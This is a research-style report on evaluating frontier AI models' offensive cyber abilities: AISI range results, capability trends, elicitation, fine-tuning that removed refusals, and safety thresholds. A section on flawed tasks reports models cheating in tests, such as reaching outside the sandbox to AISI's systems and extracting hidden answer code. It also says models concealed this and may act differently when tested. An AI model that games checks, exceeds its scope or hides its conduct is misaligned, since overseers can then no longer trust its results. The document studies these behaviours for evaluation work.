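The Institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research systems. The Institute spent five months on it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains a chain of weaknesses planted for the agent to find, Zero Energy has no deliberate route to the target. The NCSC's review found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera a la prueba de ciberataque más difícil*.

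An agent was told to obtain a reusable form of the password for the research system's main administrator account, but received no hints. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for three OpenAI models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The median times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
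|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At these prices, an attacker could run many attempts at once. A human specialist would be unlikely to work 15 hours for $168.

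Twelve successes in twelve runs are also much stronger evidence of a high success rate than three in ten. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the Institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

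GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra about two months later, in September. If only completed runs count as successes, the success rate on this range rose from zero to 100% between the two models. Jumps like this make tracking difficult, and this one happened in the domain where testers can measure progress most easily.

### The conditions behind the result

OpenAI's models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public versions. The Institute blocked internet access and monitored the models to keep them within the test.

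The models were supposed to start outside the internal network, but a mistake in a router's settings that the Institute's review had missed let them reach internal systems immediately, though they still had no login credentials. The Institute calls this starting point "a position of assumed compromise" in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore doesn't show that either Astra model could have broken in from outside. The next version of Zero Energy will fix the error and test starts from outside and inside separately.

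The router misconfiguration made the test less clean but not necessarily unrealistic, since real administrators make such mistakes too. The start was also no easier than in The Last Ones, where the agent has a foothold by design. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and still failed every time.

A bigger limitation is that no security team, human or AI, watched Zero Energy's network or responded to an attack, although its machines had automated protection. The models needed many hours, and a competent team might have noticed them and cut them off. Separate tests suggest that models haven't improved as quickly at hiding from defenders as at breaking in. The security company Irregular tested models on short challenges for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate for finding and exploiting software weaknesses rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the rate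 for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict the Institute's finding. "Hardened" probably means different things in the two tests. The Institute had to turn off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well inside the simulation. One of these protected stored passwords, and the goal of the test was to obtain a stored password. The software updates also dated from before September 2026, and the goal was narrower than an ordinary criminal's.

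But some of the simplifications made the test harder. The network lacked the size, real users and neglected old systems that give attackers opportunities in real companies. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He also cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

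The Institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a blog post that The Jakarta Post quotes. This is reasonable for the task it set, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the agents' performance. But the result does not establish a floor for attacks on real companies with working defences, because those defences could lower the success rate.

### Forecasts and results

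In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its trends report called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. In February 2026 the Institute revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

The new estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. Leaving out the slower years before that may explain part of the change. The AI Security Institute also checked whether any single model was responsible by leaving out one at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering gave a similar figure of 4.2 months.

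Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon, reaching eight hours would have taken about 23 months if the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and about 39 if it doubled every eight. Mythos Preview completed all the eight-hour tasks about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time and there were only six long tasks. The Institute didn't know whether this was a new, faster trend or a single leap, and its tasks were now too easy to settle the question.

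Public accounts of the figures left out some of this uncertainty. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to British companies about the threat. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* described the Institute's finding as a doubling of frontier models' capabilities every four months. The Institute had measured the length of task a model could complete, and nobody knows how much more damage an attacker could do when that length doubles.

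Forecasts about particular achievements were also wrong. The Institute had expected that no publicly released model would complete Zero Energy in 2026, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it the first time the Institute used the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the Institute revised its forecasts upwards throughout the year and progress still exceeded them. Models also improved while the Institute was building the range. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will double during a five-month project, so testers have to design for models much more capable than the best they can currently test.

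The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. According to TechInformed, the failures the report described included losing track of the state of an operation and failing to recover from simple errors. Mythos Preview's three completions in ten attempts were consistent with this finding, because a 30% success rate isn't reliable, but the Zero Energy results contradicted it, at least for an undefended simulation.

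According to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, the NCSC predicted in an older forecast that a fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack was unlikely before 2027. This forecast is harder to judge but may still prove correct, because no public evidence shows that anyone has carried out such an attack on a real organisation. The NCSC also predicted that AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a weakness and its exploitation, which had already fallen to days. In November 2026 it predicted that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

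In most of these errors, experts underestimated how fast models would improve. But a few forecasts from one unusually fast year are weak grounds for assuming that the next forecast will also be too cautious. An evaluator that had doubled its predictions after April might have been right about Zero Energy, but for the wrong reasons.

### When every model passes

Once a model passes a test every time, its score can't rise any further, which testers call saturation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100% on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly the better attacker there, because its median run was almost three times faster and cost about 60% less, but the success rates don't show this difference.

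Short challenges reached this stage earlier. In Irregular's tests of simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. These scores alone would have suggested little difference between the two models, but they were at opposite extremes on Zero Energy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that short challenges may be near saturation, and recommends tests with active defenders.

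Testers can restore some of the range of scores by lowering the token limit, as the Institute does with its limit of 2.5 million tokens. But the scores then increasingly measure efficiency, because a model that fails may have the skill and simply run out of tokens. Efficiency matters to an attacker who pays by the token, though these scores are little help in judging what the strongest model could do for a state with plenty of money.

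Defended ranges will be harder to build, and their results will be harder to interpret. If an agent fails, testers won't necessarily know whether it lacked the skill to attack or was too easy to detect. A simulated security team may also react faster or slower than a real one. The Institute plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response, and it will probably have to measure how often an agent gets caught as well as how often it succeeds.

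Old tests remain useful for measuring models behind the frontier. The Last Ones can no longer distinguish well between the best models, but it can show when a cheaper or freely available model catches up.

### The lag of open-weight models

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the time open-weight models take to match a closed model's ability is roughly how long defenders have before that ability is available without safeguards.

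The Institute measured this lag by finding the closed model whose performance was closest to each open-weight model's and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges it was closer to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

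The Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its estimate for ranges is based on few tests. The Institute made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

The models also differed in price. A full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap model that usually fails may still appeal to someone who plans to attack thousands of targets.

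If the lag held, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh similarly forecast that comparable abilities would probably reach open-weight models during 2027. But the AI Security Institute measured the lag using closed models from before the April leap, and cautioned that it can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that leap. Developers of open-weight models might need longer to copy whatever caused it, or they might make a sudden leap of their own.

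### Whether the tests came before the attacks

Tests give warning only if they detect an ability before attackers use it. The table lists the main test results alongside misuse that companies or governments have reported.

| Date | Test result | Reported misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First model completes an expert-level task | |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic detects an espionage campaign using Claude |
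| April 2026 | First model completes The Last Ones | |
| August 2026 | | Earliest known attacks with a tool called ARTEX |
| October 2026 | | European Commission detects an attack |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy | UK pensions department detects an attack |

Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in November 2025. It said a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's account, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made the key decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found login credentials that didn't work. Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, but outsiders have not been able to check everything it reported.

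Anthropic detected this campaign seven months before any model completed The Last Ones, so anyone waiting for a model to complete a range would have had no warning. The short challenges gave a better signal, because scores had been rising since early 2024 and a model had passed an expert-level task earlier in 2025. Ranges test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack alone. The attackers didn't need an agent that capable, because they could take over wherever it got stuck.

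The attack that the European Commission detected on its systems on 22 October 2026 is the best-documented of the later cases. According to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said its investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool. He would not say who was responsible. Politico reported that the attackers used ARTEX, a program for finding weaknesses in computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* reports that the FBI has traced attacks with ARTEX back to at least August.

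The evidence of AI use is weaker for the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The department detected the attack on 26 November and took several services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. Skilled attackers using conventional automation can also be fast. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that this was an assessment, not a completed forensic finding, and that the government had not named any tool. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that the department had not disclosed who was behind the attack. Canada's government also suffered an AI-assisted attack that autumn, according to The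 Jakarta Post.

Attacks may become harder to attribute as agents spread. RAND's researchers saw one model exploit another model's progress on a target. In a real case, investigators might find traces of both and struggle to tell which attacker did what.

If the account of the Commission attack is right, the tests came before the attacks. A model completed The Last Ones in April, and the earliest known ARTEX attacks followed about four months later. There is no good evidence that criminals had just obtained a model like Mythos Preview, although the timing fits the lag of open-weight models. ARTEX is a scaffold that works with different language models, and the public accounts don't identify the model behind the Commission attack.

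The NCSC's description of the wider rise in AI-assisted attacks since September suggests a less dramatic explanation. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and their tools did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't do, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Models with much lower scores than Mythos Preview may have been good enough for that.

The Institute's ranges measure how far an agent can get into one difficult network, so they are better suited to predicting a serious attack on a well-protected target. Another useful measure for the attacks of late 2026 would have been the cost of finding and exploiting a known weakness across, say, a thousand simulated organisations with ordinary security. The Institute already records token use and cost, and has said it will track how well AI systems find weaknesses in real-world systems.

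## How far a single result can be trusted

A pass shows that an AI system has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure may only reflect a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation, but they can't be sure when they have done enough.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an extreme example of a test that underestimated a model. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. A later project put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

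There are also limits to what a success shows. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but that may not hold for real attacks, which don't come from a standard set. Real conditions may also allow approaches that the testers never tried. This is partly why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called its Zero Energy results a floor, and why the laboratory trial in biology doesn't show that models are unable to help novices.

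### More tokens and better tools

The simplest way to raise a score is to let the model work longer. AISI points out that a fixed token limit stops the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. No model it tested could finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have made all of them look incapable of it.

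*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured this effect on seven benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the researchers raised the token limit from a typical 64,000 to 5 million. When the record of a run grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. Except in the cybersecurity tests, models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

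According to The Decoder, success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the token limit was raised from 1 million to 10 million. About 8% of the cyber tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, and on some, knowing whether an answer was right helped a good deal. Hackers often get that feedback automatically, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

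Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so a limit that was more than enough for one generation may be too low for the next. If testers never raise it, they will miss part of the improvement.

More tokens don't always help. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt at Cybench, a set of cyber challenges. The testers calculated that its success rate would have been almost the same with smaller limits. The model had used all its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, which could suggest that the limit caused the failures, but the testers suspected that it was spending tokens without making progress. They may be right, although results up to 2.5 million tokens are weak evidence of what would happen at 50 million.

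*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that the effect of a larger budget on Cybench was "real but far from uniform". On a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. The paper recommends taking a completed run and checking where a lower limit would have ended it. The model, task and run stay the same, so any difference must come from the budget.

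The most useful result is a curve of success against tokens used, which shows what attackers with small and large budgets could do. If the curve is still rising at the test's token limit, the testers have not found the model's best performance.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning, unlike a better scaffold, changes the model itself. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune them. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

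The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then gave it further training in each field.

Biology scores rose a lot, mostly because the model no longer refused and could search the web. On one written test about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. The two were about equal on tests run with SecureBio.

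In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges improved slightly, but within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. None of the other techniques the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

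These results are very different from GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%. The benefit of elicitation seems to depend on what limits the model. Removing refusals or supplying a missing tool can raise a score greatly, while more training may add little to a model that has already been trained heavily.

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have reached the model's limits, because their training data was fairly small and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those. Because the model's parameters stay public, someone could apply a training method invented in 2027 to a model that OpenAI tested with the methods of 2025.

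### Failed runs and repeated attempts

Even with perfect elicitation, a run of failures leaves some uncertainty. If an agent's true success rate is p and the runs are independent, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, testers can rule out any rate that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

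That is about 26% after 10 failed runs and 3% after 100, as in OpenAI's replication tests of GPT-4o.

An attacker who can keep trying may well succeed even if each attempt has a low chance of success. The formula used earlier for harmful requests from many users, 1 − (1 − p)^N, also gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt cost $85, roughly the price of a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's cyber ranges, all 100 would cost $8,500.

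The two formulas together show how many failed runs it takes to be reassured about a persistent attacker.

| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

An attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did could have a 95% chance of success, even though none of the testers' attempts succeeded. Few organisations could afford to run a long task 5,840 times.

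The table assumes that the runs are independent. If a broken tool spoils every run, we learn hardly more from a thousand failures than from one. An attacker also may not get 100 attempts, because defenders could notice the first few. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching public software for weaknesses, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

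Predicting the effect of repeated attempts from an average score is also risky. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 0.1% of the time on the other half. With 12 attempts at each task, it would solve about 51% of them, including nearly all of the easier half but only about 1% of the harder half. Its average success rate is about 25%, which would predict 97% if every task were equally hard. Testers need to record a success rate for each task, particularly the tasks that matter most to an attacker.

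An attacker with a limited budget also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that separate attempts helped most with questions the model answered in text and least with tasks in a computer environment, where the model can build on its earlier progress during a long run.

### Flawed tasks and models that cheat

Tests can also make a model look better than it is, for instance if a task leaks its own answer or the scoring accepts a wrong one. Faults in a test can lower scores too. AISI once set up a cyber task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

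This was one of the cases in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. It used an automated monitor to look for such attempts in its cyber tests, and found them in every model it checked. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

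These figures count attempts to cheat, successful or not, and the monitor may have missed some. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more than its capability. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

Asking the models about their cheating was not much use, because they didn't always admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the records of the runs before it publishes a capability result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. But this checking is slow, and testers working to a company's release date may not have time for it.

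Cheating can spoil a measurement even when the testers catch it. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 50% success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

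| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure, which may be too harsh, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for exploiting the test. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

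The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the gap equals roughly 18 months of progress, which is longer than most of the warning times discussed earlier. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

It isn't obvious how a misuse test should score a run in which the model cheats. An attacker doesn't care whether a model follows the rules, and a model that can break out of a test has shown a real skill. But a real target has no answer key, so a model that steals the answer from a faulty test hasn't shown that it could have done the work.

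METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its best rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That is reasonable, but trends are least helpful when a model departs from them, as Mythos Preview had done in cybersecurity a few months earlier.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a good or bad result may not carry over to ordinary use.

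### Whether a test can rule out a danger

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that current tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. The Singapore Consensus takes a similar view.

Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for judging the risk of misuse, where testers only have to find more than an attacker would, not everything a model could do. Testers can probably do this against amateurs, especially if they have a version of the model without safeguards, but they may not be able to against a state with its own specialists. If the model's parameters are public or stolen, testers lose most of their advantage.

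Testers can also miss a danger because nobody thought of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test doesn't prove that nobody could ever misuse a model. But decisions about a model rarely require that proof. They require a good estimate of what particular attackers could do with the model in the near future, and a failed test can be strong evidence about that. The gpt-oss study is a fair example because it described an attacker, used similar resources and reported how far it got.

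Evaluators also rely on safety margins, treating a model as safe only if its measured ability is well below the dangerous level. METR reasoned this way about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to make a model dangerous through automating AI research or replicating out of control. It estimated the new model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. This was in line with the trend, so METR considered the model a low-risk step.

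The margin between the measured level and the dangerous level has to cover several errors at once. If better elicitation might double the measured horizon, and a new model might double it again before the next test, the dangerous level has to be at least four times the measured one. Margins also shrink as models improve. The top of METR's range was under six hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, even with cheating counted as failure.

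Barnett and Thiergart object that testers who rely on a margin assume weaker abilities will appear as a warning well before the dangerous ones. The gap may be smaller than testers expect, or a single advance may produce both kinds at once. A better scaffold could do this overnight, without a new model. The objection is weaker for long attacks whose steps testers can follow separately, but the Zero Energy results show that a margin can disappear within two months even for these attacks.

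### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators can reduce some of this uncertainty if developers let them do more with the model. AISI, for instance, can switch off developers' cyber filters and give a model internet access, because a capable attacker would have the internet too.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before. It is partly a response to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

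| Level | What evaluators can do | What they learn from the developer | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, read its reasoning, use versions without refusal training, switch off filters | Topics in the training data, available tools, main safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 |
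| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | What the training data contains, and full internal test reports | More than 20 |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for a large jump in ability. AL3 would suit an even larger jump, or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the result.

Seeing a model's output probabilities can save many runs. If a model gives the right answer to a short question 2% of the time, an evaluator at AL2 can read that probability directly. At AL1, the evaluator would have to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the right answer once. The probabilities help much less with an agent's long tasks, where success depends on hundreds of actions.

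Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards, and the developer's staff have to spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can control most of these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator sees. They consider AL2 clearly achievable. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the full internal access of AL3 on a closed model.

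Evaluators often get less time than AL1 provides. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning, which is close to the model access in AL1. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account. METR said OpenAI's review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

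Even if METR had been able to fine-tune the model, its three estimates would probably still have disagreed. METR needed long tasks on which the model couldn't cheat, and those take time to build.

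## When a test result changes a decision

The third premise of the argument for tracking was that somebody with the power to act on the results does so, and there are now enough cases to check this. Since 2025, AI companies have tightened safeguards, restricted releases and interrupted training because of worrying results. But accidents led to some of the most drastic decisions, and companies have rewritten or dropped rules they had promised to follow.

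### If-then commitments

Many of these decisions follow a pattern called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A developer promises that if a model has a particular capability, particular protections will be in place. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

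Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He calls this ability a tripwire. A developer whose model had this ability would have to make sure that even a determined user couldn't get such advice, and that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the model. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even store it.

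Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is much harder. The ideal experiment would ask amateurs to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could allow that. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. In one, a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises the participants by chat, which shows where in the process advice helps most. Written questions are the cheapest substitute, but they can only suggest that a model is far from the tripwire, not that it has reached it.

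He therefore proposes a buffer, with the protections starting when tests suggest the tripwire is near. A company that follows this advice will often act without proof of danger, so a precautionary decision is not in itself a sign that the system has failed.

The arrangement also suits people who disagree about how soon AI models will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect strong protections next year, and someone who thinks they are decades away can expect little more than testing in the meantime.

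Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that commitment, a company can test a model poorly and find it below a threshold that it actually meets.

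### One threshold in full

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one at the Critical level opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

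The Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to zero-day exploits, which are methods of attack that use a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways.

| Part of the rule | What version 2 contains |
|---|---|
| First route | With tools, the model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems, without human help |
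| Second route | Given "only a high level desired goal", the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish |
| Tests | Automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance, followed where necessary by expert red-teaming or outside evaluation |
| Required action | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

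A warning score doesn't trigger the action automatically. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, considers the scores along with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. Some judgment is necessary because a single score can be misleading. But relying on judgment makes it hard for outsiders to predict which result would force OpenAI to stop, particularly since "many" and "well-protected" have no fixed meaning.

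*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, describes version 2 as better organised than the 2023 original. But it criticises OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

### Acting without a clear result

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. The threshold in its policy at the time, which METR quotes, was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who planned a biological attack with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that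 Opus 4 had this ability, although it had not confirmed it. It added filters to block dangerous biological and chemical advice, and made the model's parameters harder to steal.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. A model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so, but applied the safeguards anyway.

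OpenAI's threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the comparison doesn't get easier to pass as people get used to better chatbots. But a model could reach the High level in 2025 while adding very little to what a novice could already get from other models.

As far as anyone can tell, both companies acted before the danger was real. Results from that summer's laboratory trial suggest that a very large benefit to novices was unlikely. Someone could fairly call both decisions false alarms, but using a buffer to act early means accepting some false alarms. In these cases, the drawbacks were mostly extra engineering and some refusals of harmless questions.

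It is more worrying that so much depended on the companies' own caution. If one company can tighten its safeguards in response to an unclear result, a less careful company can decide that the same result isn't clear enough to act on.

### From Mythos Preview to Astra

Cybersecurity tests have produced clearer results. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. Its testers had found that the model was unusually good at discovering and exploiting unknown software flaws. That month, the model also became the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

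The company made this decision before the model had caused any known harm, but one company's restraint delays such harm only for a limited time. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the model's result on the same simulation, and open-weight models were probably only months behind.

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that some of its next models might reach the High level in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI rated a model Critical less than nine months after the warning.

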